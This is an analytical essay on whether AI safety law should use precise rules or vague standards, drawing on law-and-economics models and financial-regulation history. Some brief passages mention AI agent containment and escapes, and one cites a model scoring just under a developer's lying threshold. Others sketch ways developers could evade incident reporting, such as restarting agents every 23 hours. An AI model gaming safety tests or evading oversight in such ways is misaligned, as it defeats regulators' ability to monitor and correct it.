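The choice between a rule and a standard therefore depends partly on how often the conduct occurs. Suppose a rule on containing AI agents takes experts 1,000 hours to write and one hour to apply each time, while a standard on the same subject takes 100 hours to write and 10 hours to apply. The two take the same total time if the question comes up 100 times. If it comes up only 10 times, the standard saves about 800 hours, and if it comes up 10,000 times, the rule saves nearly 90,000.

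A loss of control that kills people is rare and may never happen. On cost alone, lawmakers should probably use a standard for it rather than write detailed rules for dozens of disasters, most of which will never occur.

But safety duties also govern ordinary decisions made long before any disaster. A developer has to decide how to contain an agent in every test, which may mean thousands of decisions a year. Kaplow's reasoning can therefore favour precise rules for routine precautions, such as logging an agent's network traffic, and a standard for events that nobody has seen before.

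A count of hours also leaves out a drawback of rarity, which is that firms have few or no past cases to learn from. Courts have heard so many car accident cases that drivers and insurers know fairly well what reasonable care requires. Kaplow points out that people are more likely to act on a law's content if they can easily find it out beforehand. When a type of catastrophe has never happened, no court has yet explained what a developer should do to prevent it, and the first to do so may be ruling after many people have died.

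Kaplow also separates when lawmakers decide a law's content from how complex that content is. People who complain that rules are crude often confuse the two. Diver's rule that pilots must retire at 60 is crude because it is simple. His tables of age, blood pressure and eyesight are also a rule, since lawmakers fix them in advance, but they are much more accurate. The EU's computing threshold is also crude because it is simple. A rule that combined computing power with test scores and the number of users might classify models better and still be fixed in advance, though it would take longer to write and apply.

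### Why uncertainty pulls both ways

*Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards* (Calfee and Craswell, 1985), a working paper for the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), uses fairly simple mathematics to address a question that Kaplow's costs don't answer, which is how much safety a firm will choose when it isn't sure what the law requires.

One of their examples is a railway whose sparks may set fire to neighbouring fields. The railway can reduce the risk by running fewer trains or buying better spark arresters. It must take reasonable care but doesn't know exactly how much a court will consider reasonable.

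This uncertainty has two opposing effects. The railway has a reason to take less care because the court may be lenient, in which case the railway pays nothing for the fires it causes. But each extra spark arrester also makes the court more likely to find the railway careful enough, which would free it from all liability. The railway may therefore take more care, possibly more than is worthwhile.

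Let x be the level of risk the railway takes, L(x) the harm it can expect to cause, and F(x) the probability that a court finds x too risky. If the court does, the railway pays for all the harm. Let x* be the best level of risk for society as a whole, counting the railway's costs as well as its neighbours'. At that level, the railway's gain from taking slightly more risk is:

[1 − F(x*)] L′(x*) − F′(x*) L(x*)

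The left-hand term is the part of the extra harm that the railway expects not to pay for. The right-hand term is the increase in its chance of being liable, multiplied by the full damages. If the left-hand term is larger, the railway takes too much risk, and if it is smaller, too little.

Calfee and Craswell show that courts' errors generally don't cancel out, even when courts are too strict as often as they are too lenient and their errors are perfectly balanced around the right level.

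They also find that firms are most likely to do too little when the right level of risk is close to zero, as it presumably is for catastrophes. Suppose the right level is a 1 in 100,000 chance of disaster per year, but a court is equally likely to accept any level between 0 and 10 in 100,000 as the limit. A firm at the right level then has only a 10% chance of being found too risky. By the formula, its incentive to take more risk is nine times as strong as its incentive to take less. A real developer might have even less reason to take care, since no company can pay for a catastrophe that costs more than the company is worth.

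### A worked example

The AI laws mostly threaten fines rather than making firms pay for all the harm they cause, so a simpler example fits them better, in which a firm would spend $5 million on safety even if no law required it. If the law clearly requires $10 million, obeying costs the firm another $5 million. The firm will obey if the expected penalty for falling short (the size of the penalty multiplied by the probability of having to pay it) is more than $5 million.

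Now suppose the law requires "appropriate" spending, and the firm thinks a court is equally likely to set the required level anywhere from 5 to 15, so the average is still 10. The table shows the firm's total cost, which is its extra spending on safety plus its expected penalty.

| Expected penalty for falling short | Cost if it stays at 5 | Cost if it spends 10 | Cost if it spends 15 | Choice under the vague standard | Choice under a clear rule of 10 |
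|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 7 | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| 8 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 5 | 10 |
| 12 | 12 | 11 | 10 | 15 | 10 |

If 10 million is the right amount to spend, the vague standard makes the firm do too little when the expected penalty is 8 million and too much when it is 12 million. The firm doesn't choose 10 million in either case. Each extra million it spends reduces its chance of falling short by 10 percentage points, which is worth a tenth of the expected penalty. Every extra million up to 15 million is therefore worth spending if the expected penalty is above 10 million, and none is if it is below.

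More generally, the required level might lie anywhere from 10 − w to 10 + w, where w is at most 5. The firm then spends 10 + w if the expected penalty exceeds 5 + w, and otherwise stays at 5. Slight vagueness therefore does little damage. With w at 1, the expected penalty must exceed 6 instead of 5 to move the firm, which then spends 11 instead of 10. If w is more than 5, a firm that stays at 5 might comply by luck, and the necessary penalty rises faster as w grows. With a range from 2 to 18, for example, it is 16.

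Schuett and colleagues expected that under vague principles, cautious firms would do too much and bold firms too little. This example shows that a firm can do either without changing its attitude to risk.

### What happens under other assumptions

The example assumes that the firm knows the range and considers every level in it equally likely. If it thought levels near 10 were more likely, it would not go all the way to 15, but would usually either stay at 5 or stop somewhere above 10. The example also assumes that the firm cares only about its average cost. Calfee and Craswell show that firms that dislike risk have a stronger reason to do too much when they must pay for the full harm.

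A more important assumption is that the penalty is the same for a narrow miss as for a total failure. Suppose instead that the penalty grows with the shortfall, so that each missing million adds 1.25 million to the expected penalty. Under a clear rule, the firm spends 10 million, because each million it spends saves it 1.25 million. Under the vague standard, it spends only 7 million, because the next million is too likely to be unnecessary. It would spend 10 million if each missing million added 2 million to the penalty.

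This matches a result of Calfee and Craswell's. If a violator pays only for the harm beyond what the law permits, uncertainty always makes it do too little, because it pays almost nothing for falling just short of the standard. Penalties under the AI laws tend toward this design. Under SB 53, the size of a penalty depends on the severity of the violation, and the EU's AI Act requires the Commission to consider the gravity and duration of an infringement.

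Regulators may also be more likely to pursue a firm the further it falls short. Baker and Raskolnikov, in *Harmful Harmless and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law*, find that greater uncertainty then leaves firms worse off. They call this their most consequential finding in a summary on the CLS Blue Sky Blog (2017). More uncertainty makes a firm more likely to end up far below what the law requires, which attracts the regulator, or far above it, which brings the firm no benefit. The firm can respond by taking slightly more or slightly less care, but neither helps it much.

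Baker and Raskolnikov are therefore not surprised that large companies lobby for clearer standards, and even accept stricter rules in exchange. The worked example gives a similar result. When the expected penalty is 8, the vague standard costs the firm 8, and it spends only 5 on safety. A clear rule requiring 12 would cost it 7. The firm would prefer the clear rule and spend much more on safety under it.

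This complicates the idea that developers benefit from vague terms because they get to interpret them. In the example, vagueness costs the firm nothing only when the expected penalty is 5 or less, because it would then ignore a clear rule as well. If a developer is happy with a vague duty, it may simply not expect anyone to enforce it. (It may also hope that vagueness will make a case against it harder to win, which the example leaves out.)

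### How large are the penalties?

The maximum penalty under SB 53 is $1 million per violation. Under the AI Act, it is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of $20 billion could be fined up to $600 million.

The table applies the worked example to such a company. In each pair of rows, the vague standard doubles the amount the company must spend to be safe from a penalty, as it does when w is 5.

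| What the company must spend to be safe | Chance of paying the maximum that makes it worthwhile under SB 53, for one violation | The same under the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| $5 million (clear rule) | None is high enough | About 0.8% |
| $10 million (vague standard) | None is high enough | About 1.7% |
| $200 million, such as a delayed release (clear rule) | None is high enough | One in three |
| $400 million (vague standard) | None is high enough | Two in three |

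SB 53's penalty for a single violation is too small to influence decisions about large expenses, even if "loss of control" were perfectly defined. In Europe, the fines are large enough for vagueness to affect the company's decision. If the company sees a 1% chance of paying the maximum fine, it spends $5 million on a precaution that the law clearly requires, but doesn't spend $10 million to be safe under a vague standard.

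These figures depend heavily on how an official counts violations. If a company promises monthly shutdown drills and holds none for a year, California's Attorney General might count one violation or twelve. Twelve violations could bring a $12 million penalty, which would be enough to pay for some precautions.

The calculation does not predict what developers will do. Few violators pay the maximum, and the Commission can fine a provider only if it acted intentionally or negligently, so a company that adopted a reasonable reading of an unclear term may well avoid a fine. A company may also fear other lawsuits, lost customers, resignations or, in Europe, an order to withdraw its model far more than a fine. Most of SB 53's effect on companies probably comes from publicity rather than its penalties.

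The example also assumes that someone outside the firm sets the required level, so it works less well for commitments developers write themselves. A developer that has made only easy, exact promises can keep them with little effort, so minimal compliance can occur even when duties aren't vague.

Reporting duties are different because a report costs little to write. If a report takes $50,000 worth of staff time, a 10% chance of a $1 million penalty for not reporting is enough to justify it. Firms are usually not penalized for reporting an event that didn't qualify, so a firm in doubt has good reason to report. Banks, for example, send the authorities huge numbers of reports about barely suspicious payments. But a firm has a reason to stay silent if the report would reveal something that could lead to lawsuits or a recall. General Motors hid a dangerous ignition switch defect from its regulator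 for years.

### What people do with unclear instructions

Instead of calculating like the firm in the example, people may use an unclear rule as an excuse, telling themselves that what they want to do is probably allowed. Molleman, Nosenzo and Venema (2023), in *Ambiguity induces opportunistic rule breaking and erodes social norms*, tested this in experiments where 3,226 participants had money at stake. Participants broke ambiguous rules substantially more often than clear ones. Seeing others break a rule made them less likely to follow it, but seeing others obey it did not make them more likely to.

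An earlier pair of experiments suggests that ambiguity does little by itself, and that people need a motive to disobey before they take advantage of an unclear law. *Social Norms, Self-Interest and Ambiguity of Legal Norms* (Feldman and Harel, 2008) compared how people comply with rules and with standards. The two had similar effects when participants had no information about how other people behaved. They differed when participants learned about the prevailing social norm, and a norm of disobeying had a much greater effect than a norm of obeying. A second study found a similar pattern with self-interest.

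Both motives exist among AI developers. A company gains from releasing a model early, and since frameworks are public, each company can see how little its competitors promise. But participants in an experiment decide alone and quickly, with small sums at stake, while a developer's decisions pass through lawyers and committees. The results should therefore apply best to choices that one employee makes under time pressure, such as when an engineer notices odd network traffic and has to decide quickly whether it is worth mentioning.

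Boussalis, Feldman and Smith (2018), in *Experimental analysis of the effect of standards on compliance and performance*, studied both whether people follow instructions and how well they work. Participants edited a document under one of eight sets of instructions, which were either general or detailed, did or did not mention good faith, and did or did not mention monitoring. Because participants could make many kinds of edits, the researchers could separate compliance with the instructions from the quality of the work.

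The researchers had expected detailed instructions combined with monitoring to improve compliance but harm performance and trust, and detailed instructions combined with an appeal to good faith to work better. The clearest result was that people given detailed instructions performed better than people given a vague standard, at least in a task like editing, where they needed guidance.

That condition matters for AI because the engineers at the leading developers know more about containment than the officials who would write detailed instructions. A small company that has never contained a dangerous agent could still learn something from such instructions. For the leading developers, detail is more useful where officials know something they don't, such as what information the emergency services need in the first hour after an incident.

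### Executives and auditors

Accounting is a closer comparison for decisions at the top of a company, because experienced professionals apply both precise and vague standards and have strong reasons to favour their employer. Accounting researchers have found almost the opposite of what Molleman and colleagues found.

Christopher Agoglia, Timothy Doupnik and George Tsakumis (2011) ran two experiments in which experienced financial executives decided how a company should report a lease. If the lease is in effect a purchase, the company must show the debt on its balance sheet. Executives often prefer to leave the debt off so that the company looks less indebted. American rules at the time used numerical thresholds. For example, a lease that covered at least 75% of an asset's useful life counted as a purchase. International standards referred instead to "the major part" of the asset's life.

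Executives were less likely to keep the debt off the balance sheet when they applied the less precise standard. If the threshold is 75%, an executive whose lease covers slightly less can point to the number and feel safe. If the threshold is "the major part", she has to consider whether a regulator or a court will later think she was hiding a debt. The study also varied the strength of the company's audit committee, the directors who oversee its accounts. A strong committee restrained executives who applied the precise standard, but made little difference when the standard was vague.

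The lease study supports vague standards only where someone is likely to challenge the executive's judgement. American executives answer to auditors, a securities regulator and shareholders who can sue. Without these checks, an executive could interpret "the major part" as freely as the participants in Molleman and colleagues' experiments interpreted ambiguous rules. AI developers in Europe now face a regulator that can challenge their interpretations. California's checks are weaker, so executives there have less reason to fear a later challenge.

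Mark Nelson, John Elliott and Robin Tarpley (2002) asked 253 auditors at one of the five largest accounting firms to describe real cases in which clients had tried to manipulate their earnings, and collected 515 examples. When an accounting standard was precise, managers tended to arrange the transaction itself to fall on the right side of a threshold, but when it was vague, they were more likely to leave the transaction alone and argue for a convenient interpretation. Auditors were less likely to demand a correction when managers matched their method to the standard in this way.

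This suggests that neither precise nor vague standards can be relied on to prevent manipulation. The evidence is limited because the auditors were recalling cases from memory, could describe only the attempts they had noticed, and may have remembered the clever ones best. Still, even these professionals found it hard to object to a transaction that met the letter of a precise rule, or to an interpretation that a vague rule allowed.

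An AI regulator may face both methods. For example, a developer that must report any agent that runs for more than 24 hours outside a test could shut down every agent after 23 hours and then restart it. A developer that must report any "serious loss of control" could leave its tests as they are and argue that an incident was not "serious". Officials would find the restarts easier to spot, provided they could see the logs.

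### Symbolic and creative compliance

Lauren Edelman, an American sociologist of law, found that vague duties can lead firms to build impressive procedures that may not achieve much, a pattern researchers usually call symbolic compliance. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned discrimination at work without defining it. In a 1992 study of 346 organisations, she traced how employers responded by setting up equal-opportunity offices, written policies and complaint procedures. These showed that an employer took the law seriously, whether or not they changed whom it hired or promoted.

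Later, Edelman and her colleagues examined about a thousand federal court decisions on discrimination. They found that judges increasingly accepted such procedures as evidence that an employer had complied, often without asking whether the procedures worked. Employers had therefore helped decide what the law meant. Symbolic offices could still do some good, since their staff sometimes pushed for real changes.

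Edelman thought this response was more likely when a law is ambiguous, regulates procedures more than results, and is hard to enforce. SB 53 fits this description fairly well, since it requires documents but sets no minimum level of safety. If courts treat a detailed framework as proof that a developer managed its risks, companies will have good reason to produce long documents. But Edelman studied ordinary employers, who are far too numerous for officials to watch closely. A regulator that supervises only a handful of developers has a much better chance of finding out whether their procedures work.

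Firms can follow the letter of a precise rule in order to defeat its purpose, so the problems with vague duties don't show that lawmakers should write precise rules instead. Doreen McBarnet, a scholar of law and business in Britain, called this creative compliance. She and Christopher Whelan studied how British companies hid their debts in the 1980s. A parent company had to include its subsidiaries' debts in its accounts. Under the Companies Act 1985, a company was a subsidiary if the parent owned more than half of its equity or controlled who sat on its board.

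Lawyers noticed that this definition depended on the number of directors, not their votes. A parent could own half of another company and appoint half of its directors, but give those directors more votes than the others. The parent then controlled the company but kept the company's debts out of its own accounts. In 1989 Parliament replaced the definition with one based on votes and on whether the parent had a "dominant influence".

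McBarnet and Whelan doubted that broader wording would solve the problem for long, because companies and their advisers press regulators to explain exactly what a broad term covers. The explanation then becomes a precise rule that companies can exploit.

Creative compliance is likely to occur in AI too, wherever a law or framework uses a number or a list. A developer that must report any agent that connects to a machine outside a list of permitted addresses could put millions of addresses on the list. Thresholds in test scores have a similar weakness, because a company can train a model to do well on a particular test. Grok 4.1 Thinking, which scored just under xAI's limit for lying, may be an example, but the score alone doesn't prove that anybody aimed for it.

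### Privacy officers and a vague law that worked

Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan, American scholars of law and technology, came to a more hopeful conclusion about vague duties. They interviewed chief privacy officers at large American companies, choosing those whom others in the field regarded as leaders. For most companies, the main federal privacy law was a general ban on "unfair or deceptive" practices, enforced by the FTC.

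The officers said uncertainty about the law gave them influence within their companies. They couldn't give their executives a checklist, so they had to keep asking what customers would object to and what the FTC might challenge next. That gave them a reason to talk to engineers who were still designing a product. In *Privacy on the Ground* (2015), Bamberger and Mulligan compared five countries and found the most ambitious practices in the United States and Germany. Companies in France and Spain, where privacy officers spent more of their time meeting formal requirements, tended to treat privacy as paperwork.

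Factors other than vagueness also affected how companies handled privacy. The FTC regularly brought cases, and state laws required companies to disclose data breaches, so failures became public and expensive. Privacy officers also shared advice through a professional association about what regulators expected. The employers Edelman studied had an equally vague duty but faced much less outside pressure, which may explain most of the difference between the two groups.

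The interviews are biased because leading privacy officers are likely to work for companies that care about privacy, and they have reason to describe their own work as important. Bamberger and Mulligan's findings show that a vague law can produce more than minimal compliance, but not how often it does.

AI developers already work under some of the same conditions. They employ safety researchers who know their counterparts at other companies, often because they used to work together. Journalists and groups such as the Midas Project examine what the companies publish. But California has no equivalent of the breach laws for AI, because SB 53 doesn't require developers to report most incidents that hurt nobody. A safety officer can more easily persuade executives to fund better containment if even a harmless escape will become public.

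### When there are only a few firms

Schuett and colleagues base their case for broad principles partly on the assumption that frontier developers can handle regulatory uncertainty. These companies can afford good lawyers, but they might use them either to find out what the law requires or to find the least demanding position they could defend.

Vague duties may lead firms to do too little. *Probabilistic Compliance*, an article in the Yale Journal on Regulation, concludes that firms tend to take more compliant positions when the law is less uncertain, and that the market for legal advice tends to reduce compliance over time. For example, a lawyer might defend an aggressive reading for one client, and if nobody challenges it, other firms could start to see it as safe. In AI this might happen quickly, because developers can read their competitors' frameworks and see which ones officials have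 not challenged.

The small number of developers also undermines the worked example's assumption that a firm's actions don't affect the level a court will require. The EU's Code asks for state-of-the-art measures, and what counts as state of the art depends partly on what the leading companies already do. If one developer spends 15 on containment, the AI Office can ask the others why they spend 5. If they all spend 5, each can defend its spending by citing the others'. A developer might even hold back a useful safeguard to keep it from becoming compulsory, although one with a cheap safeguard might publicise it to raise its rivals' costs.

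According to *Probabilistic Compliance*, a regulator can counter the effect of legal advice either by clarifying the law or by reminding firms that it is still ambiguous. Such reminders warn firms not to mistake official silence for approval. The AI Office has so few companies to supervise that it could send them by letter.

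## What does financial regulation show?

Schuett and colleagues recommend that frontier AI regulation start with broad principles, provided regulators closely oversee how companies apply them. The United Kingdom regulated its banks this way in the 2000s, and oversight was the clearest failure. Other areas of financial law also depend on loose terms, such as "systemic" importance, "material" information and "suspicious" transactions. Companies, officials and judges have worked with some of these terms for decades, so there is a record of how companies interpreted them and whether anyone could correct a bad interpretation.

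### Eleven principles and a failed bank

The Financial Services Authority (FSA) regulated British finance until 2013 under eleven short Principles for Businesses, one of which required firms to treat customers fairly. Black (2010) points out in *The Rise, Fall and Fate of Principles Based Regulation* that the FSA also had several thousand pages of detailed rules, which it interpreted in light of the principles.

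On 23 April 2007 the FSA announced that it would rely more on principles and less on detailed rules, in a statement reproduced in Mondo Visione's *UK’s Financial Services Authority Sets Out Future Of Regulation* (2007). The FSA argued that detailed rules had failed to prevent the mis-selling of financial products and could not keep up with changing markets. Senior managers and small firms also found them hard to use. In return for taking on more responsibility, firms would get lighter supervision and possibly lower capital requirements, according to Professional Adviser's *FSA to reward good 'principles' practise*.

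Each firm had to work out what a principle meant for its own business, and then discuss it with its supervisors. Trade associations could write guidance, and if the FSA confirmed it, firms that followed it had some protection from enforcement. Firms and supervisors sometimes disagreed. For example, some firms offered surveys showing that their customers were satisfied as evidence that they were selling suitable products. The FSA replied that customers who don't understand a product may be happy with one that doesn't suit them.

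The FSA could also punish a firm for breaching a principle even if the firm had broken no detailed rule. It had originally reassured firms that it would not do this. But according to Black, the share of its enforcement actions based only on principles rose from 30% in 2006–07 to 44% in 2007–08.

In September 2007, while the FSA was promoting this approach, the mortgage bank Northern Rock needed emergency support from the Bank of England. It had expanded rapidly by borrowing in the wholesale money markets instead of relying mainly on savers' deposits, and could no longer borrow enough there.

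Eighteen months earlier, an FSA panel had decided that Northern Rock needed only the lightest supervision, and had lengthened the gap between major risk reviews of the bank from two years to three. The CFO's *Risk lessons from the FSA* (2008) reports that the panel saw no serious financial analysis of the bank, because the FSA's procedures did not require any.

*The blame game* (Moore, 2008) gives more details from the FSA's internal audit. Supervisors held eight "close and continuous" meetings with Northern Rock between January 2005 and August 2007, including five on a single day and two by telephone. The five largest retail banks averaged 43 meetings, though Moore doesn't make clear over what period. Until February 2007, the teams supervising Northern Rock mainly dealt with insurance companies.

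The FSA was supposed to give Northern Rock what it called "close and continuous" supervision. According to The CFO, the supervisory team did not seem to understand that this meant regularly reassessing the bank's risks as new issues arose. Black adds that the rest of the FSA assumed the bank was getting far more attention than it was. The loose term caused confusion even inside the regulator, where a supervisor could have asked a colleague what it meant.

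### Were the principles to blame?

The FSA's Board blamed the supervision of Northern Rock and kept the principles. In a press release that Mondo Visione reproduces, the Board added that even acceptable supervision might not have changed the outcome. The Board was defending its own policy, but Parliament's Treasury Committee didn't put most of the blame on that policy either. *FSA replies to Treasury’s allegations of failure* reports that the committee held Northern Rock's directors primarily responsible for a "reckless business strategy", although it thought the FSA had also failed as a regulator. By July 2009, the committee was harsher about the FSA. *'FSA failed dreadfully' says Treasury Committee* reports that the committee criticised the FSA for lacking the confidence to follow through on unpopular decisions when the industry or politicians resisted.

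Black has better evidence that the principles were not the main problem, because the FSA had applied one of them, the duty to treat customers fairly, quite strictly to firms that sold products to the public. These firms had to show that they were fair at every stage, from designing a product to dealing with customers after a sale, and even had to send mystery shoppers to test their own sales staff. The FSA was much gentler with the wholesale business of large banks, which politicians feared losing to New York. Black suggests that the FSA's problem may have been that it was "not principles based enough".

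After the crisis, the FSA kept its eleven principles but changed how it supervised the largest firms. It increased its supervisory staff by 30% and began interviewing candidates for influential posts, rejecting 25 after 332 interviews. Hector Sants, its chief executive, said that principles do not work "with individuals who have no principles". The FSA thus supervised firms loosely before the crisis and strictly after it, under much the same wording. The crisis also changed how banks behaved, so the comparison is imperfect, but it suggests that supervision mattered more than wording. Black notes that detailed rules did not do particularly well in the crisis either.

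### The Consumer Duty

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which took over the FSA's work on how firms treat customers, introduced another broad duty, the Consumer Duty, in July 2023. It requires firms to deliver good outcomes for retail customers in the design of products, their price and value, customers' understanding of them, and customer support.

The FCA's *Enforcement Watch 2* (2026), a newsletter, shows how slowly formal enforcement can follow a broad duty. To give firms time to adapt, the FCA waited until August 2024, over a year after the duty began, to open its first investigation. By July 2026 it had 11 open investigations and had commissioned about 30 reviews by outside experts that referred to the duty. The newsletter mentions no fines under the duty.

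Supervisors can act much faster than this, often by persuading a firm to accept restrictions. When one fund manager could not show that its customers were getting fair value, the FCA invited it to sign an agreement to stop taking new investors and stop charging fees to its existing funds. The firm is now in liquidation. The FCA also reviewed how insurers valued vehicles, and expects about 270,000 motorists to receive £200 million, or roughly £740 each. It estimates that its fair-value rules save people who pay insurance premiums monthly about £157 million a year. These figures all come from the FCA, which credits some of the results partly to rules that work alongside the duty.

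In the consultation paper *CP26/23 Consumer Duty* (2026), the FCA reports that firms in some areas, especially wholesale markets, apply the duty "more widely, and more intensively, than intended". Mondaq's *Consumer Duty Recalibrated* (2026) attributes some of this to uncertainty about where the duty applies, and notes that the FCA called some reports to company boards "disproportionate".

Other firms have done too little, or at least cannot show that they have done enough. A&O Shearman's *UK FCA findings of consumer duty outcomes monitoring* (2026) reports that some firms' frameworks do not clearly define good and poor outcomes or explain the thresholds between them. Three months later, the FCA found a similar problem with prices. According to Legal 500's *Consumer Duty Under The Spotlight* (2026), some consumer finance firms justified their prices by citing their own costs, without properly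 assessing what customers got in return. However, A&O Shearman's *UK FCA on consumer duty progress and what comes next* (2026) reports that the FCA saw better board oversight and wider use of data in firms' second annual reports.

Firms also want to know what the FCA thinks the duty means. Mondaq's *A Consumer Duty Focus On Supervision And Enforcement* suggests consulting the FCA's guidance, its reports on good and bad practice, and even its speeches. The FCA now plans to clarify the duty's scope and exclude most business with customers outside the UK, with any new rules expected in early 2027. Schuett and colleagues recommend the same move from principles towards rules for AI. For the duty, this has taken more than three years, even though the FCA is an experienced regulator with many firms to learn from.

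### Banks that measured their own risk

Banking regulators have also let firms use calculations to determine what a loose standard requires. A bank must hold capital, mostly its shareholders' money, to absorb losses on its loans. Under the first Basel accord of 1988, an ordinary loan to a company had a risk weight of 100%, however safe the company was. The bank multiplied the loan by its risk weight and held 8% of the result as capital, so a $100 million loan required $8 million.

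Basel II, agreed in 2004, allowed a bank to use its own models if its supervisor approved them. The bank estimated how likely a borrower was to default and, under the advanced version, how much the bank would lose if the borrower defaulted. A formula set by the Basel Committee, an international group of banking supervisors, turned these estimates into a risk weight. If one bank's estimates led to a weight of 20% and another's led to 50% for the same loan, the first bank needed $1.6 million of capital and the second needed $4 million.

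This system gave banks much less freedom than SB 53 gives AI developers. The Basel Committee wrote the formula and defined default, which included being more than 90 days late on a significant payment. But a borrower was also in default if the bank considered full repayment unlikely, so even this definition relied partly on the bank's judgement.

In 2013 the committee asked 32 large international banks to estimate the risk of lending to the same governments, banks and companies. The banks mostly agreed on which borrowers were riskier, but disagreed about how risky they were. The committee calculated that a bank reporting a capital ratio of 10% could have reported as little as 8% or as much as 12% if its estimates had been more typical, although for 22 of the banks the difference was within one percentage point.

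Such differences can arise without cheating. The committee had chosen types of borrower that rarely default, so banks had little default data. National supervisors also applied the rules differently. In a separate analysis, the committee found that up to three quarters of the variation in banks' average risk weights came from differences in what they owned.

Other researchers found signs of self-interest in banks' risk estimates. Markus Behn, Rainer Haselmann and Vikrant Vig studied German loans and found that banks' models underestimated default rates. Loans made under the model-based approach defaulted more often than other loans, even though their risk weights were lower. Banks also charged higher interest on them, which suggests that they knew about the extra risk. Matthew Plosser and João Santos compared American banks' risk estimates for loans they had made jointly and found that banks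 with less capital tended to report lower risk for the same borrower.

The Basel Committee responded in 2017 by restricting the models. Banks could no longer estimate their own losses on loans to large companies and other banks, and several of their other estimates could not go below set minimums. The committee also set a floor, so that a bank's total assets after risk weighting cannot fall below 72.5% of what the standard method would produce. If the standard method gives $100 billion and the bank's models give $50 billion, the bank must use $72.5 billion. With a capital requirement of 8%, it needs $5.8 billion of capital instead of $4 billion. The EU began phasing in this floor in 2025.

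A floor also has a drawback. A bank whose loans really are very safe can't reduce its capital requirement below the floor, and may even decide to make riskier loans that need no more capital. But supervisors don't have to prove that a model is biased before they limit the damage it can do.

### "Systemic" importance and MetLife

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 created the Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC), a group of American regulators headed by the Treasury Secretary. FSOC can place a large nonbank financial company under Federal Reserve supervision if its distress "could pose a threat to the financial stability of the United States". People usually call such companies "systemically important". The EU's AI Act uses "systemic" for a type of risk from a model, while FSOC must decide whether a particular company's failure could damage the whole economy.

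FSOC therefore interprets the term before the company does. In December 2014 it designated MetLife, one of the country's largest insurers. MetLife sued, and in March 2016 Judge Rosemary Collyer of the federal district court in Washington cancelled the designation.

Her decision depended heavily on guidance that FSOC had published in 2012. She read the guidance as using three of its six factors, including a company's debt and existing supervision, to assess how vulnerable the company was to distress. FSOC instead assumed that MetLife was in distress and asked what would happen next. FSOC could point to the wording of the act, which concerns what distress could do and not how likely it is. But the judge held that FSOC had changed its approach without admitting it. She also faulted FSOC for not adequately supporting its predictions of losses and for refusing to consider what designation would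 cost MetLife.

The same problem could arise under SB 53, which requires thresholds for capabilities that "could pose a catastrophic risk". One developer might take this to cover anything a model could do in the worst case, while another might first ask how likely the model is to do it.

FSOC appealed, but dropped the case in January 2018 under a new administration. In 2019 it published guidance requiring it to assess the likelihood of distress and show that the benefits of a designation justified the costs. In 2023, under another administration, it removed both requirements. The act's loose term let officials adapt, but it also let them reverse policy after an election without any change to the act's wording, which makes it hard for a company to plan.

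GE Capital, another designated company, changed its business instead of going to court. Its parent, General Electric, sold most of it, and FSOC withdrew the designation in June 2016. This may be the result regulators should want, since the company became less dangerous, although General Electric had its own commercial reasons to leave finance. FSOC withdrew the designations of the insurers AIG in 2017 and Prudential in 2018, which left no company designated under this power.

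### How courts made "material" usable

American companies can be liable for misleading investors about a "material" fact. A company first decides for itself what is material, but shareholders and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) can challenge that decision in court, and the Supreme Court has gradually explained how to apply the term.

In *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976), National Industries wanted to take over TSC. TSC told its shareholders that National owned 34% of TSC's voting shares and had nominated half of its directors, but not that National's president also chaired TSC's board. The Supreme Court held that an omitted fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder would consider it important in deciding how to vote. The fact must significantly alter the "total mix" of information available. Given what shareholders already knew, the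 Court did not think the chairman's other job was so obviously important that TSC should lose without a trial.

A lower court had asked only whether a shareholder might consider the fact important. The Supreme Court feared that such a low standard would lead managers to bury shareholders in "an avalanche of trivial information".

Materiality is harder to judge for a merger that may never happen. In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), the manufacturer Basic publicly denied three times that it was in merger talks, although it was talking to another company. Some shareholders sold before the merger became public and missed the higher price. Basic wanted a precise rule under which talks become material only once the companies agree on the price and structure of the deal. The Court rejected that rule and held that materiality depends on the probability of the event and its magnitude for the company.

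Suppose a company's shares trade at $20 and a proposed merger would pay $30 per share. If the merger has a 30% chance of happening, the expected gain is 0.3 × $10 = $3 per share, or 15% of the price, and most investors would want to know about it. If the chance is 1%, the expected gain is 10 cents, or 0.5% of the price, and the talks are probably not material. A 1% chance of a bankruptcy that would make the shares worthless is an expected loss of 20 cents per share.

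The Court described balancing probability against magnitude but did not require anyone to multiply them or set a threshold. In 1999, SEC staff warned against relying only on the common rule of thumb that misstatements below 5% are immaterial. In *Matrixx Initiatives v. Siracusano* (2011), the Supreme Court held that reports that a cold remedy had destroyed patients' sense of smell could be material even if they were not statistically significant.

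"Material" is still a standard, but people can apply it. Lawyers have many decided cases to compare with their own, and investors file more than 200 securities class actions in American federal courts in a typical year. Share prices also give courts evidence that most other fields lack. If a company's shares fall by 15% when the truth comes out, the company will struggle to argue that the information didn't matter to investors. But courts took a long time to clarify the term. Basic issued its first denial in 1977, more than ten years before the Supreme Court explained how to judge it.

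### Too many suspicious transactions

American banks must report a transaction of $5,000 or more if they know, suspect or have reason to suspect that it involves money from crime. The bank judges whether a payment is suspicious before anybody else sees it. It risks a large penalty for missing a real case, but the law protects it from being sued for making a report.

In Előd Takáts's model (*A Theory of "Crying Wolf"*, 2011), when the penalty for missing a case is too high, banks report payments they barely suspect, and officials can no longer tell which reports matter.

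As a simplified example, suppose that a bank's software flags 10,000 payments. Of these, 100 have a 50% chance of being money laundering, 900 have a 5% chance, and 9,000 have a 0.5% chance. A report costs the bank $1,000, and officials have a 10% chance of discovering an unreported case and fining the bank. The bank reports a payment if the expected fine is more than $1,000. The police have time to investigate 100 reports and must choose them at random.

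| Fine for a missed case | Payments reported | Real cases among them | Real cases the police find on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| $1 million | 1,000 | 95 | About 10 |
| $10 million | 10,000 | 140 | About 1 |

Higher fines lead banks to report more real cases but leave the police worse off. Takáts suggests lowering the fines or charging banks for each report. In the example with the $1 million fine, a fee of $5,000 per report would stop the bank from reporting the 5% payments, but the strongest cases would still be worth reporting.

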